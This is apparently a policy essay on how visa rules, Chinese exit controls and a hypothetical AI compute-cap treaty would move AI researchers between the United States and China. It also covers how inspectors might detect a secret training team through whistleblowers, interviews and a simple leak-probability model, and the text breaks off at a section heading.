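Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and writes reports without step-by-step instructions. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that developed it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). American policy contributed to the move, because the US Treasury had questioned a funding round led by American investors (The Straits Times' *When Singapore-based firms clash with Chinese regulators*).

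Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators almost immediately began investigating, among other things, whether Manus should have obtained an export licence before it moved its staff and technology. The Financial Times reported that the authorities barred two of the three founders from leaving China during the investigation.

On 27 April 2026 the regulators ordered the companies to undo the purchase. Meta cut Manus off from its internal data in June, while the founders discussed raising about $1 billion for a buyback, according to The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*. Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again, citing "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)).

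Manus is known for a product built on other companies' models, so Meta lost few people who could run frontier training. The reversal matters more as a precedent, because Chinese officials undid the deal after the staff had moved and the investors had been paid. They could do this partly because two founders were in China and partly because Meta chose to comply. An engineer who had settled in California, with no company to sell and no close family in China, would be much harder to bring back.

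MiroMind, an AI company founded by the Chinese games billionaire Chen Tianqiao, received a warning before it had sold anything. It employs more than 60 scientists in places including Singapore, Tokyo and Seattle, and most of its employees are Chinese citizens who work in Chinese. In January 2026 it told its staff to leave China, and by April it had no staff there, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS, citing the Washington Post.

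Officials contacted Chen's team in March and cautioned it against moving technology out of the country unilaterally. Chen told Bloomberg that he resolved the matter by forbidding staff to share code or information across borders and by minimising the movement of people and data, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up, which has scientists in Singapore*. He compared these restrictions to "cutting off our own limbs".

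Dai Jifeng, a Tsinghua professor who had been a key scientist at MiroMind, told the Washington Post that he left because the company tried to make him move abroad. Chen denied this. If Dai's account is right, employers as well as governments can pressure researchers to move to another country.

### China's offer to foreigners

China has also been trying to attract foreign scientists. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who can apply without an employer or host institution in China. The terms are generous for a visitor, but the government did not make clear how far the visa allows ordinary employment, and permanent residence remains rare. Some Chinese-born researchers may also need such a visa, because people who settle abroad and take another nationality lose their Chinese citizenship.

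China's main science funding agency also offers grants of one to three million yuan (roughly $140,000 to $420,000) to researchers under 40 who come from abroad to work full-time in China. The grants can equip a small university group but, like the Qiming Plan's salaries, can't match pay at a frontier lab.

Foreign researchers have been slow to move to China. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, contrasts China's recruitment drive with the 30-to-1 ratio of Chinese AI researchers in the United States to American ones in China. The imbalance is partly because China produces many more researchers. In The Economist's conference sample, authors with Chinese first degrees outnumbered those with American ones by about four to one. After adjusting for that, a researcher from China is about seven times as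 likely to work in the United States as an American researcher is to work in China.

The ratio is weak evidence about the K visa, because it covers 2025, when the visa began only in October, and includes people who moved many years ago. But the number of foreign recruits would have to grow many times over to noticeably enlarge China's talent pool. Language is an obstacle, since much of the work at Chinese labs is done in Chinese.

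### How quickly the rules could change

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on movement | How quickly officials could tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American student visas | Foreign students | Keeps people out; revocation can force them to leave | Days |
| Proclamation 10043 | Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain institutional links | Keeps people out | Days, by a new proclamation |
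| H-1B fees | Employers of foreign workers | Keeps people out | Days by proclamation, if courts allow it; months by formal rule |
| Green-card limits | Applicants, by country of birth | Makes it harder to stay | Years for the annual limits, which need an act of Congress; days to slow processing |
| Deemed-export controls | Employers of foreign citizens without green cards | Keeps people out of some jobs | Days or weeks |
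| Chinese travel approval | People on the list and some relatives | Keeps people in | At once |
| Chinese exit bans | Citizens accused of breaking technology-transfer rules, among others | Keeps people in | At once |
| Chinese technology-export review | Companies that move staff and technology abroad | Keeps teams in, or discourages their sale | Weeks or months |
| K visa and research grants | Foreign scientists and researchers living abroad | Brings people in | Days to restrict; years to build up |

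In the United States, the legal route matters a great deal. Courts blocked the H-1B payment because agencies had skipped the usual steps of publishing a draft and considering public comments. Congress exempted export controls from most of that procedure, so the Commerce Department can issue a rule that takes effect on publication. It can also write to a single company and require a licence for a particular technology. A president who wanted to cut off Chinese citizens' access to frontier training code within a week would therefore have a better chance with export controls than with a visa fee.

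Chinese officials face fewer procedural obstacles than American officials. They published the exit regulation about six weeks before it took effect, but they notified individuals of the travel curbs privately. American rules can also change faster than their effects appear. For example, a ban on new doctoral students would not leave the labs short of mid-career engineers until years later.

### Whether restrictions drive people away

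*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) measured how political tension affected students. Between 2016 and 2019, science and engineering trainees from China became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the United States afterwards. Both groups became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries instead. The data predate the 2020 proclamation and the H-1B fee, so they reflect a changing political climate more than any one rule. They also show that researchers who avoid or leave the United States do not always go to China.

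Restrictions on work visas can also move jobs abroad. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2023), the economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies added about 0.4 jobs at their foreign branches for each H-1B visa they failed to get, and the most international companies added about 0.9. The jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada. An American company could keep a researcher who failed to get a visa by employing them abroad, but an American breakout could not count on staff in China.

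The same argument applies to China, with less evidence so far. People on the travel list can't easily leave, but younger engineers who are not yet on it can. The Straits Times notes that the policy may force engineers with global ambitions to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. It may also discourage researchers abroad from returning. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said China had done well at bringing talent back but "it now seems these might be one way journeys" (ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). MiroMind cut back in China after the Manus investigation began, which suggests that scrutiny can push out a whole team, though Chen may have had other reasons.

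By a rough calculation, a small deterrent effect would cancel the travel list's benefit. Suppose the list covers 1,000 people, 1% of whom would otherwise emigrate each year. It would then keep ten people a year in China. About 60 established researchers return from the United States each year, at the rate estimated earlier. If fear of being unable to leave deterred one in six of them, China would lose as many people as the list kept. Any young engineers who left early would add to the loss.

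Ten people on the list would be more valuable than ten returnees, however. Those on the list know what their companies are building now, so an American lab could learn a great deal by hiring one of them, while each additional returnee adds less than the one before. Walsh thinks the controls are unsurprising, given the pay that American companies offer. The travel curbs probably help China, at least for several years, when they apply to a few dozen leaders with current secrets. Extending them to thousands of ordinary engineers would prevent few damaging departures and give many more people a reason to leave early or stay abroad.

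## How would a compute agreement move researchers between the countries?

The present visa and exit rules date from a period of open competition. A compute cap would change what researchers could lawfully work on, and therefore where many of them would want to live. No such agreement has existed, so any forecast must rely on researchers' likely incentives and on imperfect precedents. The most useful precedents are the American government's treatment of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen and the Western grants paid to Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

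A cap would first free specialists from frontier work. If suspicion then grew, each government would try to control where they went. If the agreement collapsed, both governments would try to reassemble their teams at the same time.

### While the cap holds

Under Plan A, companies would keep training large models, so few people would lose their work. The MIRI draft would displace many more. Scher notes that AI companies could still serve their existing models, but they would have to stop frontier research. The draft bans work on better training methods, on training spread across unmonitored sites and on more efficient chips. It encourages research on applications such as drug discovery, new materials and robots for specific tasks.

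Some specialists would therefore stay in practice much better than others:

| Specialists | Lawful work under the MIRI draft | Practice they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and pre-training researchers | Small runs, and approved medium-sized runs with known methods | Judging a very large run |
| Reinforcement-learning staff | Limited post-training for particular applications | Reinforcement learning at scale |
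| Infrastructure engineers | Keeping clusters running for existing models | Synchronising thousands of chips on one job |
| Accelerator-software engineers | Maintaining kernels for existing models | Kernels and communication for large-scale training |
| Data and evaluation staff | Preparing application data, and testing models for inspectors | Choosing the data for a frontier model |

Even the infrastructure engineers might lose much of their skill. Scher and colleagues propose letting inspectors slow the links between chips, because training needs far faster links than running a finished model does. The engineers would then maintain clusters on which nobody could practise large training runs.

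Labs could afford to keep their pre-training researchers, since existing models would still bring in money. But they would have no commercial reason to offer very large pay packages once no competitor could release a better model. A lab that expected the cap to fail might keep a few dozen people as insurance, and a government might pay it to keep more. A team of 340 people, about the size of the Llama 3 project, would cost roughly $100 million a year at $300,000 each, which either government could easily afford.

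Many of the others would look for applied work, and some would find it in China. Kelvin Sun, who runs a company that tracks AI talent, says pay, computing power and research freedom attract the best researchers. "Cash gets people in the door; compute and impact are what keep them," he says in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. A strict cap would remove America's advantage in computing power for frontier research. China would keep its advantages in hardware, suppliers and factories, which matter more to someone who has moved from language models to robots.

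Visa rules could speed up this movement. By a rough estimate, American labs employ 1,000 Chinese-origin technical staff. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 400 of them are on temporary visas, half of those 400 lose their jobs, and a quarter of those 200 go to China. Visa holders who lose their jobs normally have 60 days to find another sponsor, so these 50 people would arrive within months. That is about as many as the established researchers who now return in a year, and nearly all 50 would have worked inside a frontier lab, which is not true of today's returnees.

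Others might continue illegally. Scher guesses informally that criminalizing frontier research would reduce total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. American and Chinese companies employ about 7,000 technical staff by the estimates given earlier, so the remaining effort would equal that of 70 to 700 people. The work of 700 people would be enough for one or two projects the size of Llama 3 if everyone worked together, but lawbreakers scattered over many places could hardly do that.

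The guess is a poor guide to how many people would join a breakout, because it concerns people who defy the law. A government that broke out would ask researchers to do the work and would have no reason to prosecute them. Fear of prison before the breakout would still have an indirect effect, because fewer people would have kept up their skills.

### What the draft treaty does with people

Most of the MIRI draft's provisions on researchers concern monitoring. Each government would create or empower an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish anyone who did banned work. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned research, possibly with someone from the interviewee's own government present. Inspectors could also track where these people worked.

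The draft forbids governments from assisting banned research in any way, including by hosting, supervising or teaching it. An engineer could therefore lawfully leave an American lab for ByteDance, but might break the law by teaching colleagues there how to improve a training method.

The article on monitoring and penalties provides no money for people who lose their work. In their commentary on it, Scher and colleagues suggest adding incentives to the penalties, and cite the centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists. They also cite Project Overcast, which brought German rocket engineers into American employment after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. A negotiated treaty would need to specify details such as who pays, for how long and for what work.

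The draft would require governments to offer asylum or similar protection to people who report violations, and to their families, and to provide safe-conduct travel documents. It also prohibits governments from retaliating by restricting a whistleblower's movement, which would conflict with China's current travel approvals. American law has precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge. A 1949 act let in up to 100 defectors and immediate family members a year, and a 1992 act offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

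Governments could also use asylum to recruit researchers. A government might grant asylum to a rival's best engineer on weak evidence of a treaty violation, and the rival would see the treaty as a pretext for poaching talent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with paying whistleblowers, which other governments might see as paying their citizens to betray them.

### What became of Soviet weapons scientists

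The end of the Soviet Union is the best precedent for releasing specialists with dangerous skills. Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that Iran or North Korea would hire the specialists who lost their pay. Few of these specialists sold secrets, according to Schweitzer (2000) in *Swords into Market Shares*, while tens of thousands left their laboratories to become traders and handymen in Russian cities.

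About 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries trying to develop such weapons. One former laboratory director wrote in his memoir that in March 1992 he was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

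The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), an intergovernmental organisation in Moscow, gave such people grants for peaceful research. Over 17 years, it spent more than $850 million on over 2,700 projects, on subjects such as vaccines and radioactive waste, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. That is about $50 million a year. The United States spent more than $1.2 billion between 1991 and 2008 on all its efforts to stop weapons expertise from spreading out of the former Soviet states, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*.

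In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) examined whether Western grants made scientists less willing to work for hostile states. They surveyed over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received such grants. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 21% of the whole group would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among people with Western grants and 25% among people without them. (Equal groups with those shares would average 18.5%, so the published figures don't quite fit together.)

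The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but the grants may not have caused it. Scientists who won grants may have had better prospects at home already. But they were also less willing to go than scientists who had won only Russian grants, who were presumably able too. The ISTC programme paid for the survey. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the survey out of its institutes, so the results leave out many of the people who mattered most. Ball and Gerber also measured only what people said they would consider, and far more people consider going than go.

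The grants probably helped. How far the result applies to AI is less clear, because Soviet scientists were poor and a pre-training researcher laid off by an American lab would not be. The survey also asked Russians about moving to foreign dictatorships, whereas many AI researchers who moved to China would be going home. A modest grant would give them little reason to stay away from their parents, though it might matter more to someone who had lost interesting work and wanted to do it again.

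### As suspicion grows

If either government began to suspect the other of cheating, it would have reasons to recall its own citizens, exclude the other country's citizens from sensitive work, or stop people from leaving. These restrictions would hurt the United States more. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports Ma and Yang's estimate that only 34% of the roughly 3,500 NeurIPS authors in their sample who work in America took their first degree there. Of the 4,100 who work in China, 97% took their first degree in China.

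If all these researchers returned to the country where they earned their first degree, the United States would have about 1,200 of them and China 4,000. That would never happen, since many immigrants are American citizens and Indians and Europeans would have no reason to leave. If all the Chinese-origin researchers left and no one else did, the United States would keep roughly 2,000 to 2,300 and China would have around 5,400. Even a tenth of that movement would transfer 120 to 150 people.

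Family and property would give researchers reasons to stay and reasons to move. A researcher in California may have ageing parents in Shanghai, but also a house, children at an American school and shares in a lab that they would lose by resigning. A returnee in Beijing may have savings in the United States. The MIRI draft lists visa bans and asset restrictions among the measures to try before using force, and either could affect someone who took no part in a violation.

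Rumours that the border would close could be enough to make researchers move. A Chinese researcher in America who planned to go home in five years would have a strong reason to go now, and one in China who wanted to settle in America would hurry to leave. Departures on either side would then look like preparation for a breakout, which would strengthen the case for closing the border. Li Yaqi, who studies the two countries' AI industries at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, worries that less movement would also leave each country less able to understand how the other works. That would make innocent behaviour harder to recognise, which is a problem for a treaty that depends on mutual confidence.

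The United States first excluded Qian Xuesen from secret work and then detained him. Qian had applied for American citizenship in 1949, but decided to return to China after losing his security clearance the next year. American officials stopped him at the border, held him for two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his knowledge of rockets would go out of date. During that time he continued to teach and wrote a book on control theory. The United States let him go in 1955, around the time China freed 11 captured American airmen. China put him in charge of a new missile research academy in 1956 and tested a missile with a nuclear warhead ten years later.

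Holding Qian in the United States delayed his work for China, but his exclusion had given him the reason to leave. His case is famous because it turned out badly for the United States, and many other Chinese scientists stayed in America and had ordinary careers. China received missiles and advisers from the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, so it would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly.

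Waiting for a researcher's knowledge to go out of date would work even less well under a strict cap. Rocketry advanced while Qian was waiting, but under the MIRI draft nobody could lawfully advance frontier training, so what a researcher knew when the cap began could still be the best available knowledge five years later. Their practical skill would fade, but their memory of which designs failed would keep most of its value. Under Plan A, that memory would lose value much faster because both countries would keep advancing.

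### After a collapse

The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing country to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to remove or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under supervision. The withdrawal article contains no similar requirement for people. A government could spend the year rehiring its former frontier staff for permitted work, so P, the time needed to gather the people, would be close to zero when the notice ran out. If the government had complied, it would no longer have the chips, but if it had refused to give them up, it could start a breakout almost at once.

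The monitoring provisions would make rehiring easier, because an agency that had kept in touch with every former frontier researcher would have an up-to-date list of people to contact.

How many researchers would still be useful depends on how long the cap had lasted. The table assumes that it lasts eight years and that a fixed share of people drop out each year through retirement, illness, new careers or loss of skill. It starts from the earlier estimates of technical staff at American and Chinese companies. It also assumes that 100 people in the United States and 50 in China could lead a large training run. The total of 150 is David Luan's upper limit, but the split between the countries is invented.

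| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the start | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| After eight years, losing 10% a year | 1,720 | 1,290 |
| After eight years, losing 20% a year | 670 | 500 |
| Leaders at the start | 100 | 50 |
| After eight years, losing 10% a year | 43 | 22 |
| After eight years, losing 20% a year | 17 | 8 |

Either country would still have enough staff for one project, even at the higher rate. Leaders would be much scarcer, and no successors would have learned the job by running large jobs themselves, so a few moves would matter far more than they do now. If four of the 17 leaders in America had come from China and all four went back, the United States would have 13 and China 12.

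Most such moves would have to happen before the agreement collapsed, since both governments can close their borders to particular people within days. Which country could use a specialist would therefore depend largely on where that person had settled while the agreement held. Some would be in Britain, Canada or Singapore, and available to whichever side recruited them first. The United States would probably find it easier to recruit most of these, because of its alliances and its pay, but a Chinese citizen in Singapore might be easier for China to recall.

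### Free movement, retention or conversion

A treaty could let researchers move and change jobs freely. It could instead have each country keep the researchers it already has, through exit controls or a joint ban on cross-border hiring. Or the parties could pay frontier specialists to switch to safety research or applied work.

| Policy | Effect on an American breakout | Effect on a Chinese breakout |
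|---|---|---|
| Free movement | Loses some Chinese-origin staff, but can still recruit worldwide | Gains know-how from American labs; shorter preparatory research |
| Mutual retention | Keeps its immigrant staff, some of them unwilling | Keeps nearly all its staff, but gains little experience of the largest clusters |
| Paid conversion | Longer research and lower utilisation as skills fade | The same, with less large-cluster experience to lose |

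Free movement is the least burdensome option for governments and leaves each country with many people who understand the other. But it would also let a government planning a breakout openly hire its rival's specialists until it withdrew from the agreement. By the earlier estimate, a handful of the right people would save China months only on a model beyond the published frontier. Under the MIRI draft, free movement is therefore a fairly small risk if the other side could stop a breakout at its first forbidden model, and a larger risk if the project could continue well past that model.

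Mutual retention would preserve America's lead in running very large clusters, so China would have more reason to refuse it. It would also stop people who had done nothing wrong from leaving. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified and China has only signed, protects the freedom to leave any country, with exceptions for national security and a few other purposes. Keeping researchers in the country would not ensure that they did good work, and announcing the rule would set off a rush to leave before it took effect.

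Keeping researchers at home would not keep their knowledge there either. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the loss of Soviet weapons expertise increasingly came from training foreign specialists in the former Soviet Union, which required no emigration. In 1998 Russia closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds. The US National Academies warned that one or two spies like Klaus Fuchs could cause damage even if nobody emigrated, and that hostile governments could get information from scientists who travelled or used the internet.

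Paid conversion is the only one of these policies that would make breakout take longer in both countries, because it takes people away from frontier training wherever they live. Supporting the 1,000 most experienced specialists at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year. That is six times the ISTC's average annual spending, but very little for two governments that feared superintelligence.

However, a government can reverse the conversion. Safety researchers train and test models, so they retain many of the skills a breakout needs, and an institute that employed several hundred of them would in effect be a reserve team. In 1999 the US Congress's audit office found a similar problem in Russia, where some scientists paid by a related American programme were still working on Russian weapons.

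Spreading people across many employers would reduce this risk. A government might need several months to rebuild a team from dozens of hospitals, robot makers and universities, but could redirect an existing institute within a week or two. Dispersal would also hurt safety research, which often needs people to work closely together. A compromise would be to send most engineers into applied jobs and put the safety researchers in institutes with both American and Chinese staff, where neither government could easily redirect the work alone. The host country could still withdraw from such an institute. In August 2010, Russia's president announced that his country would leave the ISTC, which was still funding research.

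## Could a secret training team stay hidden?

However a treaty dealt with frontier specialists, each government would want to know whether the other had secretly reassembled a team. A few hundred people could probably keep a training project secret for a year or two if ordinary leaks were the only risk. Offering insiders protected contact with inspectors, large rewards and asylum could make secrecy much harder, more so in the United States than in China.

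Tracking specialists can help reveal a secret training team because they are few and easy to identify. Companies name them in technical reports, and journalists report where some of the best-known go when they leave. The people who could tamper with monitoring equipment are also few. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites one academic's estimate that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students.

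### What Flerov noticed in the journals

The best-known case of someone detecting a secret project from its scientists' behaviour dates from the Second World War. In spring 1939, a group of physicists in America tried to get colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission because it might lead to a bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* says that leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused, so papers continued to appear for about another year. The editors of *Physical Review* then withheld research relevant to the bomb until 1946, according to APS News (2024).

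Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving in the air force when he looked for new research on fission. He found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that those countries had made the research secret because they were trying to build a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to senior scientists and officials, and finally to Stalin.

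It's uncertain how much Flerov's letters achieved. The biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for science, later recalled them as one of the essential factors in the Soviet decision to start a bomb programme. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter addressed to him. Moscow had also received better evidence in October 1941, a spy's copy of a British report on how to build a bomb, but the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered work on uranium only in September 1942, after information about German research had reached him by another route, according to the historian David Holloway in the museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018).

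Flerov was right about the United States, but the same lack of papers misled him about Germany, which had only a small project and decided not to pursue a bomb. Missing papers can suggest that a government has made a subject secret, but they reveal very little about how much progress the government has made.

The method would be weaker for AI. American labs already publish little about their best models, so further silence would hardly stand out. The MIRI draft would also require frontier researchers to stop their frontier work, so innocent and guilty researchers would stop publishing it equally abruptly. Inspectors would learn more by looking for people who vanished from permitted fields, such as chip maintenance or drug discovery.

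Job changes have a similar problem. If a tenth of China's roughly 3,000 frontier staff changed employer each year, 300 people would move for ordinary reasons, and inspectors might not notice a secret team of 100 among them. But most people who change jobs soon turn up at another employer, as many of ByteDance's former specialists did at Tencent. Inspectors would do better to look for people who leave and have no visible new employer, particularly if several of them have complementary skills.

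### Whistleblower channels

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use equipment in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Much of the equipment still needs years of development, but governments could start talking to people almost at once. Someone who helped disable a monitoring device could also report the tampering, so the methods that rely on people help protect the equipment.

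Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, eight of which address covert projects, and he ranks whistleblowers first among those eight. Governments would set up secure channels, some anonymous, for anyone to report a secret project. He cites the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Some people on a secret project might report it without payment because they feared what they were building.

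Anonymity is hard to guarantee in a country whose government may be monitoring its researchers' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employers regularly send all relevant staff to a nearby office guarded by the inspecting side. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Staff could also review what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. An engineer unaware of any violation might still notice that the company had declared a cluster idle when it was busy.

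These visits would cover only people the government admitted were relevant. They would also need its cooperation, though a refusal to send someone would itself be suspicious. Rewards might attract false accusations, which governments could discourage by paying only for confirmed reports. A treaty violation produces no fine that could pay informants, so the parties would need a fund. Even a single reward of $100 million would be cheap for a government that believes the alternative is a rival having superintelligence.

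Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either would be, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues' judgement seems safer for a state project, since most whistleblower programmes have dealt with companies that broke the law, not governments that had vetted their staff and could imprison them.

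### Interviews

Inspectors would interview specialists and officials about what they had worked on since the cap began, and compare their answers. People who had agreed on a false story beforehand may struggle to keep it consistent under questions they did not expect. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

MIRI suggests having an official from the interviewee's own country present. This would protect interviewees from threats or recruitment attempts, but few would admit to a secret project in front of their own government. Baker and colleagues would instead limit the questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance, so that staff could tell their company if inspectors asked for trade secrets.

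Lie detectors would be of limited help. American intelligence agencies use polygraphs to screen their staff, but a 2003 review by the US National Research Council did not find them reliable for this. Suppose inspectors tested 3,000 specialists, 100 of whom worked on a secret project, with a machine that flagged 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. It would flag 80 members of the project and 290 innocent people. If there were no project, it would flag 300 people, so inspectors who were unsure of the machine's error rate could not tell whether 370 flags meant a secret project or just more false alarms than expected. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

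### Staff lists and role checks

Inspectors would need a list of people to interview. Each side would declare who had worked on frontier training and where they worked now. Inspectors would then compare the list with old papers, contributor lists and social media. They could also check whether each person they interviewed knew what someone in their job should know, and whether the number of people in each role was normal. If an employer sent impostors, each of them would know about the deception and could report it.

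UN weapons inspections in Iraq are the closest precedent. In 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to get the names of everyone associated with Iraq's weapons programmes and to interview them outside the country. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Council that Iraq had named about 400 people from its chemical, biological and missile programmes, although earlier inspectors knew of more than 3,500. His inspectors had asked to interview 11 people in Baghdad, and none had agreed to talk without an Iraqi official present.

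Independent records exposed the gap in Iraq's list, and old contributor lists might expose similar gaps for AI. But Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programme of the kind that the American and British governments alleged. A government may leave names out because it fears spies, resents the inspections or keeps poor records. An incomplete list would therefore justify more questions, but would be weak grounds for military action.

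Lists also go out of date, and they would omit graduates who had joined a secret project straight from university. This weakness is limited because a team that had to go beyond published methods would want at least a few experienced researchers, whom the lists would identify.

### Intelligence on known specialists

National intelligence agencies can watch for specialists who change employers, receive unexplained income or suddenly move to another city. They can also intercept messages, follow payments for chips and recruit informants. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to each rely on its own analysis, even if an international body shared its findings with both.

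From SALT I in 1972 to New START, arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow allowed each side to monitor the other with its own technical means, mainly satellites, and forbade interference with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically reads published science for signs of undeclared nuclear work, much as Flerov did. According to Baker and colleagues, it has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

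Satellites are less useful for monitoring AI, because research leaves little to photograph apart from data centres. Intelligence agencies would therefore depend more on informants and intercepted messages. Governments often can't share such evidence without exposing the source, so a third country might have to take an accusation on trust. Agencies would also struggle to find a project staffed by people they had never heard of, which is why Scher lists the search for unknown suspects as a separate mechanism.

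His catalogue contains several other mechanisms that use people:

| Mechanism | What it would check or do | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions | Whether each will state that no banned research is under way | American executives must certify their companies' accounts | Would not stop a competent state project |
| Resident auditors | Daily work at declared organisations | Government inspectors work full-time at every American nuclear power plant | Do not see undeclared sites |
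| Search warrants and surprise inspections | Files, computers and notes of suspects | The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice | No state has ever used that right |
| Sting operations | Whether specialists would join an illegal project | Police use them against drug dealers and weapons buyers | Could look like one government recruiting another's citizens |
| Public orders from leaders | Tell staff that taking part is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders | In 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to report activities outside its charter | Leaders can say one thing and order another |

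Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to detect covert projects, but he is unsure how easily governments could verify a research ban.

### A model of leaks

A simple formula gives the chance that a secret lasts. If each of N people has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, the chance that it survives t years is:

**S = (1 − p)^(N × t)**

The physicist David Robert Grimes developed a model of this kind to test popular conspiracy theories. His paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) estimated p from known scandals. The figures in his *Correction* (2016) use 5 × 10^−6, or one in 200,000 per person per year. Nobody has measured p for an agreement that offers rewards and asylum. The table uses an illustrative value of one in 1,000, which is 200 times higher.

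| People who know | Years | Chance of staying secret at 1 in 200,000 | Chance of staying secret at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 100 | 2 | 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.8% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.5% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 99.0% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 97.5% | 0.7% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but he is thinking of secrets kept for decades. In his corrected example of a single past event, a conspiracy of about 1,328 people has a 5% chance of exposure within ten years. At that rate, ordinary leaks would be very unlikely to expose a breakout lasting 15 months.

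The formula also gives the rate verifiers would need. For an even chance of exposing a team of 340 within 15 months, p would have to be about one in 600. For a team of 1,000, one in 1,800 would be enough.

N is probably larger than the training team. Baker and colleagues list others who might know something: officials who ordered the project, builders and guards at the data centre, chip and power suppliers, and staff in finance and procurement. A project with 340 researchers and engineers might easily have 500 to 1,000 people who could reveal it, although many would see only a small part and not realise what it meant.

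### Problems with the model

The formula assumes that people decide independently, but members of one team share the same leaders, pay, fears and beliefs about their work. Suppose the average rate is one in 1,000 a year, but the team is equally likely to be completely loyal or to have a rate of one in 500. The chance that a team of 1,000 keeps its secret would then be 57% instead of 37% over one year, and about 50% instead of 0.7% over five years. Verifiers who relied on the simple formula would be far too confident that a secret team would be exposed.

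The rate also changes over time. It could rise if a colleague defected safely and collected a reward, or if the project began to frighten its staff. It could fall if the government arrested someone, or if war with the other country seemed close.

In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), one critic called the values Grimes had used "completely unsupportable", and Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing probabilities in 1972. Grimes corrected his equations for groups that shrink over time, but his results for a group of constant size did not change. His formula still gives odd results at high leak rates. In the version he gives in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, the yearly hazard can never exceed one, so even a million people who were each very likely to leak would have a 37% chance of keeping a secret for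 a year. The simpler formula above avoids this problem and gives almost the same results when p is tiny.

His estimate of p is harder to correct. He could study only conspiracies that had come to light, which would make p too high if many others stayed secret. He also had to estimate how many people knew each secret, and p would be too low if he counted people who knew nothing. The errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. His figure is best treated as rough evidence that people who have no safe way to report a secret, and little to gain from it, very rarely reveal it.

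A leak exposes the team only if it reaches someone who believes it. Beria had a detailed and accurate report on the British bomb project and did nothing with it for months. If the other government acted on only one report in ten, a leak rate of one in 1,000 people per year would in effect become one in 10,000, and a team of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of going a year without being exposed by a leak.

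### The Soviet programme that stayed hidden

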